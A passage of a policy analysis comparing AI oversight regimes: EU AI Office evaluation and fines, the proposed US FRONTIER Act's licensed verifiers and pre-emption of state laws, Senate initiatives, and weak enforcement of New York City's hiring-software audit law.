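A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators, with a public call open for at least 20 business days, and found none. The second exception could apply often, because very few organizations can test for biological or hacking dangers, and a company that offers poor terms may get no applicants.

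Results go to the European Commission's AI Office in a confidential report, which gives European officials more information than any American state gives its own. The public may see very little, because it gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

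The possible fines are much larger than the American ones. The Commission can impose up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, and California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum. But the fines only matter if the Commission is willing to impose them, and its power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026.

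### Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would create a national system of outside checks on AI developers. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with requirements that depend partly on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing organizations to verify that developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks, and could revoke a license if an organization's work proved unreliable.

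That description of the licenses comes from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification and supports the bill. Even Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Revoking licenses has a similar weakness, because in the case of catastrophes the clearest proof that a verifier was careless may arrive too late to help. The government would therefore need to recheck some of each verifier's work.

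The bill could also weaken or replace state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The draft package the bill came from would also block, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Developers would welcome one set of rules, and a federal audit would cover companies wherever they are. But if a weaker version of the bill passed before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

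In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December on a combined package. Any bill lapses if it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles for an AI law that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings in 2027 on the findings of GAO's test.

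Hassan's hearings are the clearest sign that a published chatbot test has influenced Congress, but she requested the test, so her interest came first. GAO had even less influence on the FRONTIER Act, because its report appeared four months after the bill. The attack on Hugging Face didn't inspire the act either, since Obernolte and Trahan had released the draft package on June 4, more than a month before the attack. Although neither the report nor the attack put mandatory testing on the agenda, both may still help to pass a law, because a legislator who already wants such testing can use a vivid failure to persuade colleagues.

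### New York City's missing audits

A law that requires companies to publish audits may produce very few audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit online.

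For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these audit summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18, or about 5 percent. They couldn't say how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that has a person glance at each result can decide that it isn't covered. An employer with no posted summary might therefore not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might be ignoring the law.

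The city did little to check whether companies were complying. It relied largely on complaints, but job applicants can't complain about being rejected by software if they don't know it happened. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

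The penalties were also low for a law that was so rarely enforced. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. If an audit costs $20,000 and the city would fine an unaudited employer $44,000 for 30 days of use, a 5 percent chance of being caught makes the expected fine only $2,200. An audit would be cheaper only if that chance were above 45 percent. An employer that expects an embarrassing result has even less reason to pay for an audit.

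The frontier laws should avoid the worst of this. They cover a handful of well-known companies, and coverage depends mostly on revenue and the computing power used in training, so a developer can't easily pretend to be exempt. Journalists would notice a missing report within days, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card. New York's problem would recur under laws for the many smaller companies that build chatbots on other firms' models. A regulator could reduce it by requiring every company that offers such a chatbot to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it is exempt, then checking a random sample of both.
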